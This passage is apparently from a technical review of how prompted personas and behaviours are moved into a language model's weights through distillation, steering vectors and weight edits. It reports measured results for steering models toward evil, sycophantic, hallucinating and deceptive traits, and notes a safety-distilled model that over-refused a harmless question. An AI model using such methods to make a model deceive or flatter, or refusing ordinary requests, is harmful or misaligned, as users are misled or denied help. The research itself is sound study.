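Learning from its own text is slow because the student, without the extra context, soon drifts into generic text, where the teacher's predictions are mostly the same as its own. On the chemistry task, the average gap between their predictions was 3.3 times as large in the first quarter of a reply as in the last. Something similar could happen with a persona. If the student has already written two earnest paragraphs about microwaves, even a teacher with the sarcastic prompt may continue in earnest, and the student then learns little from the rest of the reply.

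Talaei and colleagues therefore combined the two sources. The student generates the text by default, but the teacher supplies the next token wherever the two models' predictions differ by more than a set threshold. In one experiment, the teacher supplied up to 43% of the tokens early in training and 1% to 5% by the end. Training on this mixture gave 73.5% on the chemistry questions and caused the least forgetting. Average accuracy on six general tests fell by 6.6 points with off-policy training, 4.5 points with on-policy training and 1.4 points with the mixture.

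Most of that forgetting showed up on a test of following precise instructions, where the original model scored 72.9%. The score fell to 48.4% with off-policy training and 49.5% with on-policy training, so on-policy training alone did little to protect this skill. With the mixture, it fell only to 66.8%. The amount of forgetting also depends on the model, as Talaei and colleagues saw hardly any with Qwen3-4B under any method.

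### Personas and values

All these tasks have right answers, unlike most dispositions. Xu and colleagues ran the closest on-policy test of personas, training Qwen2.5-7B to play characters from novels. The teacher was given a profile of about 2,000 tokens, and the student a summary of about 100. The summary stayed in the student's prompt after training, so the study tested moving most, but not all, of a persona into the weights.

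The source of the text mattered more than the direction of the KL divergence here too. On a benchmark of role-playing quality scored from 1 to 5, the full method reached 3.51. Replacing the student's own dialogues with off-policy ones lowered this to 3.29. Using only forward KL or only reverse KL gave nearly the same score (3.37 and 3.38).

The full method mixed the two, using more reverse KL where the teacher was confident, such as in a catchphrase, and more forward KL where many continuations were acceptable, such as in a greeting. That is sensible for a character with fixed opinions but varied small talk. Xu and colleagues did not repeat their main training runs, so the method's 0.13-point advantage over reverse KL alone is uncertain.

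The characters trained with the full method also stayed fairly consistent in long conversations. Between 10 and 60 turns, their score for consistency with the profile fell from 88.2 to 83.0, compared with a fall from 82.0 to 60.0 for supervised fine-tuning. The training dialogues were up to 40 turns long, so the student could have learned to drift out of character as prompted models do. It may have avoided this partly because Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to filter out replies and dialogues that were out of character. This filtering makes the character steadier, but it also means that the student no longer simply copies the prompted model.

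Values have proved harder to distill well. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a set of safety principles and used reverse KL to distill its behavior into Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text. When they compared the trained model's answers with the original's, the trained model won 64.5% of comparisons on safety but only 25.0% on helpfulness, where 50% means no change. Its answers became short and formulaic. For example, when asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and condemned them, but the trained model declined to help.

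Part of this is the student accurately copying the teacher, whose answers the principles had already made shorter and more cautious. Wen and colleagues argue that reverse KL then amplified the effect by penalizing the student for writing anything the teacher was unlikely to write. Adding forward KL at positions where the teacher was uncertain brought the helpfulness win rate back to 45.9% but reduced the safety win rate to 50.8%, erasing almost all of the safety gain.

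They solved this by fine-tuning the teacher before distillation, with the principles in its context, on a mixture of safe answers and the original model's ordinary answers. The resulting student won 77.8% of comparisons on safety and 81.3% on helpfulness. This is clearly the better result for a company that wants a safe and useful assistant. But the student no longer copies the original model's prompted behavior, which they had in effect judged not good enough to make permanent.

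### Behavior the student never shows

On-policy training can fail completely when the prompt calls for something the student never does without it. In *EDGE-OPD*, Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues (2026) tried to teach NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B to call itself "EdgeRunner AI". The teacher's prompt contained the name and an instruction to use it. After ordinary on-policy distillation, the student used the name in 0% of its answers to questions about its identity. It had never written the name during training, so the teacher's feedback never reinforced it.

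Reverse KL contributes to this problem. With q for the student's probability of a token and p for the teacher's, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score is

q · (ln(q/p) − KL),

where KL is the current value of the reverse divergence. The factor q makes the push very weak for tokens that the student considers unlikely. In the earlier example, the teacher gave "brilliant" a probability of 0.70 and the student gave it 0.05. The slope was −0.65 with forward KL, but it is only −0.18 with reverse KL. If the student's probability were 0.001, the slopes would be −0.70 and −0.008. The method of Lazaridis and colleagues is more extreme still, because it adjusts the student only on the tokens it actually wrote. Forward KL over the whole vocabulary might have worked better, since a student that writes "I am" gives the teacher a chance to supply the name.

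Lazaridis and colleagues instead let the student see the prompt while writing half of the training replies, and removed the prompt when computing the student's probabilities for the loss. The best versions of the trained models gave the new name in 52% to 67% of their answers.

Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Distillation*, found a related benefit in agents that play games and use websites. They trained models to repeat actions that the models had chosen with advice in the context, but with the advice removed. In the best case, the share of tasks solved at least once in 128 attempts rose by about 14 percentage points over the original model. Training on text written with extra context can therefore introduce behavior that the model would otherwise rarely try.

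For the sarcastic assistant, this suggests training first on text the teacher wrote with the prompt, then switching to the student's own text once the student makes jokes without the prompt. Starting with the teacher's text matters more for a name, a catchphrase or an unusual format than for a general tone, because most models are already sarcastic occasionally.

### Choosing the teacher

The teacher can keep its original weights or change along with the student. If it changes, a single model acts as the teacher when given the prompt and as the student without it, so every update changes both. Ye and colleagues found that this worked much worse than keeping the teacher frozen. On medical questions, Qwen2.5-3B reached 56.8% with a frozen teacher and 50.0% with a self-updating one. On Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, Qwen3-4B reached 53.9% with a frozen teacher and 18.8% with a self-updating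 one. Training with the self-updating teacher sometimes became unstable, which they attribute to the constantly changing training target.

A frozen teacher is also the natural choice for fidelity, because it is the prompted model that the student is supposed to copy. A self-updating teacher might become more sarcastic as sarcasm enters the shared weights, and then train the student to be more sarcastic than the original. Xu and colleagues compromised by moving the teacher's weights 0.5% of the way toward the student's at each step. This keeps training steadier, but the teacher still changes over time.

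A larger model can also serve as the teacher. Ye and colleagues gave smaller Qwen3 models notes that Qwen3-8B had written on solving mathematics problems. Having the notes in context could make the smaller models worse, but distilling from Qwen3-8B with the notes in its context improved them. Similarly, a small model that handles a complicated persona prompt badly may still learn the persona from a larger model that handles it well, though it would then copy the larger model's version.

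### Which prompts distill well?

Testing a prompt before distilling it can be misleading, because a prompt can help a model a great deal while it is in the context even if the model learns nothing from distilling it. Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, using a simulated household in which an agent received a secret key after completing its task and scored by submitting the key. With the key already in its context, Qwen3-4B succeeded 98.1% of the time, usually without doing the task. Training on that context brought no improvement because every new task had a different key.

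They also gave the teacher a complete record of how to do the task, ending with either the right key or a wrong one. The wrong key lowered the teacher's success by 25 points but had practically no effect on the student's success after training. When they paired the right key with a record of a different task, the teacher's success stayed high, but the student's nearly halved. Training transferred the method, while the teacher's score depended heavily on the key.

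A better predictor was how much the context changed the probabilities the model assigned to its own text. Zou and colleagues took text that the student had written without the context, computed each token's log probability with and without the context, and averaged the absolute differences. Across three benchmarks and three models, one of them with 30 billion parameters, this measure rose with the improvement from training in eight of nine combinations. It can still mislead, because records of failed attempts changed the probabilities more than records of successful ones but improved the model less. A refined version measured whether the context lowered the probability of the student's mistakes in particular. It correlated positively with the results in all nine combinations, although the correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.94.

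In these experiments, the agent's context changes from task to task. A fixed system prompt is safer in this respect, because whatever the student learns from it applies to every conversation. But many real prompts mix a persona with details such as the user's name or the current date. Like the secret key, these details help while they are in the context but are useless or wrong once they are in the weights, so an engineer should remove them before distilling.

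An engineer can also easily apply the simpler measure to a persona by collecting the model's ordinary replies and checking how much the prompt changes their probabilities. If "be sarcastic" hardly changes them, the student has little to learn. If it changes them a lot, the engineer still has to read some of the prompted replies to judge whether the sarcasm is good.

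## How much of a prompt can a steering vector carry?

A steering vector is tiny compared with the weight changes from distillation. In Llama-3.1-8B it consists of 4,096 numbers, and the simplest way to compute one requires no training. It can reproduce a general tone fairly well, but it works poorly for prompts that call for different behavior at different moments. Increasing its strength to compensate soon makes the text incoherent.

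### The recipe for a persona vector

The best-known *prompt-derived steering vectors* are persona vectors, introduced in *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) uses the same pipeline and describes its steps.

For the sarcastic assistant, an engineer would write five system prompts that elicit sarcasm and five that suppress it, such as "Always answer sincerely." The model answers 20 questions ten times each under every prompt, which produces 1,000 replies for each set of five prompts. A judge model scores every reply for the trait and for coherence. The engineer discards incoherent replies and those that don't follow the prompt, such as an earnest answer to a prompt that asks for sarcasm. *Persona Matters* (2026), which applied the recipe to traits relevant to teaching, kept only replies that scored at least 50 out of 100 on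 both trait and coherence.

The software records the activations at one layer of the model, averages them over all the tokens of the replies, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (mean activations in sarcastic replies) − (mean activations in sincere replies).

Researchers call this calculation *difference in means*. Suppose a layer had only two activations, one tracking sarcasm and the other kitchen appliances. If the sarcastic replies average (5, 3) and the sincere ones average (1, 3), the vector is (4, 0). The appliance values cancel because both sets of replies answer the same questions.

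As with any steering vector, the software then adds α·v to the activations h at that layer. A negative strength α suppresses the trait. The engineer finds a good layer and α by experiment. Layers near the middle usually work best, and Chen and colleagues chose layer 16 or 20, depending on the model and trait.

The steering vector copies the prompted model less directly than distillation is meant to. It captures the difference between sarcasm and sincerity, whereas the prompt moves the model from its default behavior to sarcasm. The vector also reflects the different words in the two sets of replies, and the recipe doesn't match α to the strength of the original prompt.

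### What a constant vector misses

Heyman and Vandeputte measured a prompt's effect on a model's activations by running the same reply through the model with and without the prompt, then subtracting the activations at each token. In Llama-3.2-3B, prompts for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) shifted the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. The strong shifts tended to occur at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could turn sycophantic or stay neutral.

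Suppose the sarcastic assistant's reply contains "there is a brilliant", and the prompt shifts the activations along the sarcasm direction by 0 at "there", 0 at "is", 6 at "a" and 2 at "brilliant". The shift is largest at "a" because the activations there determine whether the next word is "brilliant" or "terrible". A constant vector with the same average adds 2 at every token, which is unnecessary at "there" and "is" and only a third of what is needed at "a".

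The total error, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences, is √24 ≈ 4.9. Without steering it would be √40 ≈ 6.3, so the constant vector helps a little. If the engineer triples the strength to get the full 6 at "a", the error rises to √88 ≈ 9.4, which is worse than not steering.

Something similar happens in real models. When Heyman and Vandeputte added a constant vector at one layer, the activations at that layer were further from the prompted model's than they were without steering. Later layers partly corrected this, and their activations were closer to the prompted model's than without steering.

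### Choosing the strength for each token

Heyman and Vandeputte's alternative, *Prompt Steering Replacement*, calculates a separate strength for every token from the activations at that token:

h + α · max(0, h·w + b) · z.

Here z is the steering direction, and w and b are trained numbers that set how strongly to apply it. If h·w + b is negative, the maximum is zero and the activations don't change. In the example, h·w + b might come to −3, −1, 6 and 2, which gives the correct shifts of 0, 0, 6 and 2.

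Training adjusts z, w and b to bring the steered activations close to the prompted ones, using replies that the prompted model wrote. The method is a kind of distillation into a small add-on. Like off-policy distillation, it has the weakness that it never trains on text the steered model wrote.

A stronger vector usually produces more of the trait but less coherent text, so a trait score is hard to interpret without the coherence score. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore adjusted the strength of each method until coherence reached 80 out of 100, and again until it matched the prompted model's. The table shows average scores for three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). In each pair, the left number is the score at a coherence of 80 and the right number is the score at the prompted model's coherence.

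| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 46.1 / 28.9 | 49.8 / 30.2 | 74.8 / 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 79.3 / 57.4 | 89.0 / 50.1 | 71.6 / 48.8 |
| Token-specific, one layer | 91.1 / 66.8 | 98.8 / 74.7 | 83.3 / 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 98.9 / 95.8 | 98.9 / 91.3 | 96.1 / 83.6 |
| Token-specific, all layers | 98.6 / 92.5 | 99.2 / 96.4 | 96.8 / 83.9 |
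| Prompt | – / 91.5 | – / 95.7 | – / 71.6 |

Whether the vector or the prompt scores higher depends on the coherence level. At equal coherence in Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary difference-in-means vector scores 34.8, about half the prompt's 71.6. In the two Llama models, it reaches less than a third of the prompt's score. The vector scores 74.8 in Qwen at a coherence of 80, but the prompted model was evidently more coherent than that.

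When steering a single layer, varying the strength by token scores 9 to 25 points higher than a constant vector trained the same way, with coherence matched to the prompted model's. Steering all the layers helps even more, and the constant and token-specific versions then score nearly the same. So the need to vary the strength by token explains only part of why the simple vector falls short. With constant vectors at every layer, the model seems able to redistribute the effect to the right tokens.

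The best versions score higher than the prompt, so again they don't copy it exactly. In Qwen2.5-7B, the token-specific version at all layers scores 12 points higher. This is probably partly because the training data was filtered to include only replies in which the prompt had worked.

The activations are better evidence of fidelity. From layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B onward, this version's activations were closer to the prompted model's than those produced by a differently worded prompt for the same trait. But Heyman and Vandeputte measured this on text the prompted model had written, so the steered model might still diverge from the prompted model when it writes its own.

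### Instructions that don't fit in one direction

Steering vectors carry tone more easily than formatting. Heyman and Vandeputte also tested formatting instructions, such as avoiding commas or answering in JSON, a structured data format. In Gemma-2-9B, a trained constant vector at one layer raised the share of correctly formatted answers only from 11.4% to 13.4%. The best token-specific version reached 71.9%, compared with 85.7% for the prompt. For several kinds of instruction, training hardly brought the activations closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that the prompt's effect did not lie along a single direction.

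Some instructions also contain a detail that can change, such as the number in "write three sections", which a vector for dividing text into sections cannot express. When Heyman and Vandeputte left out such instructions, their best version beat the prompt in three of four models, though not in Gemma-2-9B.

They also used *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that asks a model to work a given concept into its answers. *AxBench* originally found that prompting beat every other method, with fine-tuning next. In Gemma-2-9B, on a scale from 0 to 2, the best steering method, token-specific steering at all layers, scored 1.120, slightly above the prompt's 1.075. The simpler difference-in-means method scored only 0.322. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the best steering method beat the prompt more clearly, but its answers were less relevant to the question than the prompted ones.

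### Dispositions and identities

How well a steering vector reproduces a prompt's effect depends as much on the kind of behavior as on the method. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (later retitled *What Can We Actually Steer?*), Bas and Novak (2025) computed difference-in-means vectors for 50 behaviors in Llama-3.1-8B and added them at layer 15. They compared the results with those of prompts such as "You are" followed by a persona description. The table shows average trait scores out of 100.

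| Behavior | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can adjust an inner tendency but cannot supply knowledge. This fits the scores, but a prompt that merely names Marie Curie doesn't supply her biography either, so the model must already know it. The difference may be that a prompt lets the model mention radium when the conversation turns to chemistry and Warsaw when it turns to childhood, while a constant vector shifts the model's activations in the same direction at every token.

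Steering's match with prompting on personality traits is also less impressive than it looks, because the two were not compared at equal coherence. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama-3.1-8B and 82.4 for a prompted version of GPT-4. The steering averages pool all trials, apparently including strengths far above the best one, so they probably overstate how much a well-chosen strength reduces coherence and relevance. But when Heyman and Vandeputte steered the same model with difference-in-means vectors, the vectors scored 30.2 against the prompt's 95.7 at equal coherence. Their traits were more extreme than extraversion, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary personality traits.

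Bas and Novak found no easy way to predict which vectors would work. How strongly the positive and negative examples differed had practically no correlation with how well the vector worked (−0.045). Stronger steering increased the trait only up to a point, after which both the trait and the quality of the text declined. For a vegan persona they studied in detail, computing the vector from more examples made higher strengths usable.

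Bas and Novak also mention a comparison with fine-tuning in their methods section, but the paper contains no results from it, and they do not appear to have published any since.

Other evidence suggests that the simple recipe can't produce some dispositions. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 67 behaviors, such as thoroughness and conciseness. The vectors reliably changed the behavior they were computed for in 52 cases in Gemma-3-4B, 52 in Gemma-3-12B and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B. Since roughly a quarter of vectors may not work, an engineer has to test each one before relying on it.

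### New tasks and several traits at once

A system prompt applies to whatever the user asks for next, whether a recipe or a cover letter. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested whether steering vectors are as flexible. They computed vectors for 36 writing styles, including sarcasm, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each vector, they chose the layer and strength that produced the style most strongly while keeping coherence at 75 or above.

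Styles that affect a whole text, such as a formal tone, an informal tone or bullet points, worked best. Rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration were among the worst. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, so one would expect a vector that pushes equally everywhere to fail at it.

Subbiah and colleagues tuned the vectors on short questions, such as how to improve one's public speaking. When they used the same vectors for writing summaries and emails, many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries. Addressing the reader as "you" and dividing the text with headers transferred poorly in both models, while the style of a tweet came through more strongly than before. Part of the change may come from the scoring, because the new tasks used a different judge and a different scale. Still, a vector that makes chat replies sarcastic may do little when the user asks for a summary,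 so the engineer would have to test it on summaries too.

Real prompts usually ask for several traits, such as sarcasm, brevity and a formal tone. One way to steer for all of them is to compute a vector for each and add the vectors together. Subbiah and colleagues tried five ways of combining two vectors, and all of them weakened the traits. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method that best preserved the traits lost an average of 15.7 points per trait compared with steering for one at a time, and its coherence was only 56.0. Another method kept coherence at 87.6 but lost 22.7 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest loss was 20.1 points, at a coherence of 75.9. One trait also often dominated the other.

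With four vectors, most methods produced hardly any of the requested styles, or none. For the most coherent methods, the arithmetic explains part of this. They scale every vector to length 1, take the average and multiply it by a fixed α:

α · (v₁/‖v₁‖ + … + vₙ/‖vₙ‖) / n.

α is divided equally among the vectors, so each gets half when there are two and a quarter when there are four. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising α as the number of traits grows, which means retuning it for every combination. An engineer could instead compute one vector from a prompt that asks for all four traits. Subbiah and colleagues did not test this, and a single direction might still miss parts of the prompt.

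### How steered text breaks down

As steering gets stronger, coherence fails in a fairly regular way. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) steered the sentiment, topic, readability and toxicity of summaries in 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. At high strengths, the models first invented facts that fit the steering, such as good news to make a summary more positive. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the trait. Steering content, such as sentiment, led to more invention than steering style, such as readability.

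Toxicity was the hardest trait to produce. Llama-3.1-8B wrote toxic summaries only at steering strengths that also badly damaged the text, probably because it was safety-trained not to write them. A persona that conflicts with a model's training may therefore have a narrow range of usable strengths, or none.

Braun and colleagues report some of the few results on larger models, which stayed coherent at steering strengths that ruined the text of smaller ones. But prompting improved even more with size. Steering controlled small models more strongly than prompting did, while the two were about equal in large models, where prompting also did less harm to the text. So the case for replacing a prompt with a vector may be weaker in a large model, even though the vector works better there.

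Standard tests can miss the breakdown. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B toward six personas and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For five of the six personas, scores fell by no more than 0.5%, even at steering strengths that made the models' ordinary replies incoherent. A model can apparently still answer multiple-choice questions when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph, which is a reason to read a steered model's longer replies as well.

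Steering can change behaviors other than the target even when the text stays coherent. Ong and colleagues found that steering one behavior significantly changed about 22 to 33 of the 66 others. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for vectors in random directions. A single pattern, in which replies became either longer and more elaborate or shorter and plainer, accounted for about 64% of the variation.

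The side effects between two traits could also run in opposite directions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. A steering vector that faithfully copies a prompt should have the same side effects as the prompt, but Ong and colleagues did not compare the two.

### Steering fewer parts of the model

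Steering only the parts of the model that produce the persona can limit the damage. Each layer has *attention heads*, which gather information from earlier tokens and add their results to the activations. A normal steering vector acts on the sum of everything the layers have computed so far. Izawa and colleagues argue that this also amplifies information unrelated to the persona, so they looked for the heads that contribute most to the persona.

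Izawa and colleagues found three such heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B and three in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In each model, the same three stood out for all six personas. When they gave Qwen2.5-7B a persona prompt but switched off these heads and similar ones in two other layers, the persona weakened sharply while coherence held steady. The prompt evidently works partly through these heads, so steering them is closer to what the prompt does.

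Izawa and colleagues then compared the average trait scores that each method could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For a humorous persona in Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary steering averaged 17.8 and steering the three heads averaged 60.7. Across tests of strengthening and suppressing personas, steering the heads worked best in 11 of 12 cases in Qwen2.5-7B and 9 of 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. The three exceptions in Llama all involved making the model more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination.

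This is probably the most useful remedy for an engineer who already has a difference-in-means vector, since it uses the same calculation in a different place. It may be harder to apply to larger models. Izawa and colleagues found similar heads in models with 12 and 30 billion parameters, but those heads were spread over several layers.

Another remedy is to steer only a few tokens of the prompt and none of the reply. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), Bao, Li and colleagues trained vectors to add to the first two and last two tokens of the user's message. The model draws on its stored results for these tokens throughout the reply, much as it does with a system prompt. Leaving the reply's own tokens unsteered disrupts the model's later calculations less.

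The benefit is clearest in mathematics. Bao and colleagues steered models toward unrelated concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while the models solved grade-school problems. The table shows the percentage of problems the models answered correctly when steered with vectors trained on the objective that gave the best steering scores.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
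| No steering | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Prompt | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Vector on every token | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 50.3 | 66.8 | 79.2 |

Steering every token nearly destroyed the models' ability to do arithmetic, while steering only four tokens restored most of it. The prompt still harmed arithmetic the least, and it was also better at bringing in the concept on these problems, scoring 1.47 in Qwen2.5-32B compared with 1.08 for the four-token vector. On the shorter requests in *AxBench*, the four-token vector beat the prompt in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-32B but not in Gemma-2-9B.

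Bao and colleagues found that steering vectors for the prompt and steering vectors for the whole text work differently and point in different directions. A vector applied to four tokens therefore needs its own training, and an engineer cannot reuse a persona vector for this purpose.

Because the four-token vector acts through so few tokens, its influence could also fade over a long conversation, unless the software steers each new user message as well. A system prompt's influence fades in the same way, which is what made a permanent behavior attractive in the first place. On the mathematics prompts, which were about 1,000 tokens long, the four-token vector brought in the concept less well than a vector on every token in the two Gemma models, but better in Qwen2.5-32B.

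## How can a steering vector be made part of the weights?

Once a steering vector is in the weights, the model runs like any other. If the model has the right kind of parameter, adding the vector takes one step and gives exactly the same result as steering at run time. Many popular open models lack such a parameter, so the result is only approximate, though it can produce the trait more strongly than the original vector did.

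### From vector to matrix

Much of a language model consists of linear layers. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W and sometimes adds a fixed vector b, called the *bias*. Steering its output with a vector s gives

(Wx + b) + s = Wx + (b + s).

Adding s to the bias once therefore has the same effect as adding it on every run. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence to describe steering as a special case of changing a model's parameters. The new bias has all the weaknesses of a constant vector.

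However, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, note that Gemma and Llama no longer have these biases. An engineer could add one, but the software would have to support a nonstandard model. An engineer could instead change W, but W multiplies the input, so the effect would depend on the input.

The simplest such change uses the average input μ:

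ΔW = s μᵀ / ‖μ‖².

Here s μᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is sᵢ · μⱼ, and ‖μ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of μ. The matrix has *rank one*, which means that its output always lies along a single direction, in this case s. For an input x, it adds

ΔW x = s · (μ·x) / ‖μ‖².

When x equals μ, the fraction is 1 and the output shifts by exactly s. Suppose the sarcasm vector s is (4, 0) and the average input μ is (2, −1). Then ‖μ‖² is 5, and ΔW has the rows (1.6, −0.8) and (0, 0).

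| Input | Run-time steering adds | Changed weights add |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1), the average | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| (4, −1) | (4, 0) | (7.2, 0) |
| (0, −1) | (4, 0) | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (4, 0) | (−0.8, 0) |

The inputs (4, −1) and (0, −1) average to μ, and their shifts average to s, but the first shift is nine times as large as the second. The input (0, 1) even gets a small shift toward sincerity.

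This unevenness is not necessarily bad, since real prompts also push unevenly, but the formula does not ensure that the strong pushes occur where the prompt's would.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the main limitation of a steering vector is that it applies the same push to every input. Steering trained to adapt to the input came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, with only 0.04% as many trained parameters. The tasks had right answers, so the result is weak evidence about personas.

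### Amplifying what the model already does

One kind of steering fits into W exactly. *Amplification* strengthens whatever a layer already writes along a direction d of length 1:

W′ = W + a · d dᵀW.

If d is the sarcasm direction (1, 0) and a is 0.5, an output of (2, 3) becomes (3, 3), but (0, 3) stays the same because it has no sarcasm component to amplify. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) points out that amplification therefore cannot create a behavior that isn't already present.

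They used it to make five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answer more briefly. The average reply shrank from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. But every test question came with an instruction to give a very brief summary, so the edit made the models respond more strongly to that instruction. It is unclear whether they would also have been brief without it.

Glass and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether such edits survive further training. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning on general data, the three Llama models were still at least as brief as before, but Qwen3-14B kept only 29% of the effect and SOLAR-10.7B lost all of it. Training reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average across all their experiments, so these two models had evidently learned another way to write long replies. An engineer who fine-tunes an edited model should test the behavior again, because inspecting the weights would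 not reveal the loss.

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) separately edits each attention head and each neuron in the layers between them. Sun and colleagues compare each component's average output with the steering vector. They strengthen components that point toward the trait, weaken those that point away from it, and leave alone those with little connection to it. Each edit has the most effect on inputs for which the component's output already points toward or away from the trait. Mathematically, this is amplification with a separate strength for each component.

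In tests, Steer2Edit beat the best run-time steering method by 17.2% on safety and 9.8% on truthfulness when the models did equally well on other tasks. Most of the edits for safety and truthfulness were to a few attention heads, whereas shortening a model's reasoning required changes to neurons in many layers. So an engineer may not know in advance which part of the model to edit for a new disposition.

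### Training-Free Task Vectors

A *task vector* is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original weights. Adding all of it to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model, and subtracting it pushes the model away from the trained behavior. Getting a task vector normally requires fine-tuning the model. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) compute a substitute from a steering vector.

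They begin with the *singular value decomposition*, a calculation that splits any matrix into simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how much of the input lies along the direction vᵢ, multiplies the result by the strength σᵢ, and sends it out along the direction uᵢ. Perin and colleagues keep the input directions and strengths but replace every output direction with the steering vector, scaled to length 1 and written s̄:

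ΔW = s̄ · (Σᵢ sign(μ·vᵢ) σᵢ vᵢ)ᵀ.

The layer's weights then become W + α · ΔW. The inputs that the layer normally responds to most strongly now also produce the strongest push toward the trait.

The sign term, +1 or −1, is needed because the sign of each vᵢ is arbitrary: the decomposition is equally valid with −uᵢ and −vᵢ in place of uᵢ and vᵢ. Suppose W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 3). The input directions are the two axes, with strengths 1 and 3. For the average input (2, −1), the signs are + and −, so the sum in parentheses is (1, −3), and the average input gets a push of 1 · 2 + (−3) · (−1) = 5 toward sarcasm. Without the signs, it would get 2 − 3 = −1, a push toward sincerity.

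ΔW is as large as W by the usual measure of a matrix's size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so an α of 0.04 means a change 4% as large as W. Perin and colleagues chose α values between 0.03 and 0.05 and edited the output matrices of the attention heads in 6 to 17 layers.

They compared the method with run-time persona vectors, Steer2Edit, ordinary task vectors and *contrastive weight steering*, a method by Fierro and Roger. Contrastive weight steering fine-tunes one copy of the model toward a trait and another away from it, then subtracts the second copy's weights from the first's:

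θ_new = θ + k · (θ₊ − θ₋).

The subtraction removes changes that both copies share, such as adapting to the format of the training questions. The multiplier k sets the strength.

For each method, Perin and colleagues reported the highest trait score achieved with coherence at 70 or above. The table also includes scores from a separate test in which the original models answered the same questions with system prompts that elicit the trait.

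| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: evil | Llama: hallucination | Llama: sycophancy | Qwen 2.5 7B: evil | Qwen: hallucination | Qwen: sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time steering | 14.06 | 61.51 | 63.86 | 8.58 | 88.96 | 90.46 |
| Steer2Edit | 26.69 | 89.25 | 81.44 | 5.04 | 94.23 | 50.39 |
| Training-free task vector | 63.26 | 98.55 | 94.64 | 61.96 | 99.80 | 89.78 |
| Contrastive weight steering | 90.67 | 99.09 | 87.13 | 65.64 | 99.96 | 91.02 |
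| Fine-tuned task vector | 95.62 | 94.54 | 89.55 | 74.45 | 73.98 | 60.13 |
| Prompted model | 95.42 | 97.53 | 92.06 | 69.85 | 79.94 | 64.72 |

The training-free task vector beat run-time steering in five of the six cases and nearly tied in the sixth. It also had little effect on standard test scores. For the evil trait in Llama, the unchanged model scored 68.26 on MMLU, compared with 68.27 with the training-free vector, 67.29 with run-time steering and 65.21 with the fine-tuned vector. Accuracy on grade-school math fell from 77.1% to 76.4% with the training-free vector and to 60.0% with the fine-tuned one.

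Contrastive weight steering was less predictable. It barely changed math accuracy for some traits but cut Llama's to 36.1% for hallucination. The chosen multipliers ranged from 4 to 18, so the final weights lay well beyond any that training had produced, which may explain the lost accuracy.

The margin over run-time steering is probably somewhat exaggerated. Perin and colleagues steered one layer but edited at least six, and they tried only five steering strengths, so the best one may have been well short of the coherence limit. The evil version of Llama with the training-free vector was right at the limit, with a coherence of 70.55. In a fairer test, they applied both methods to the same single layer over a range of strengths, and the edited weights still gave more of the trait for the same MMLU score. But Izawa and colleagues found that MMLU is a poor guide to coherence, so a comparison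 at equal coherence would have been more convincing.

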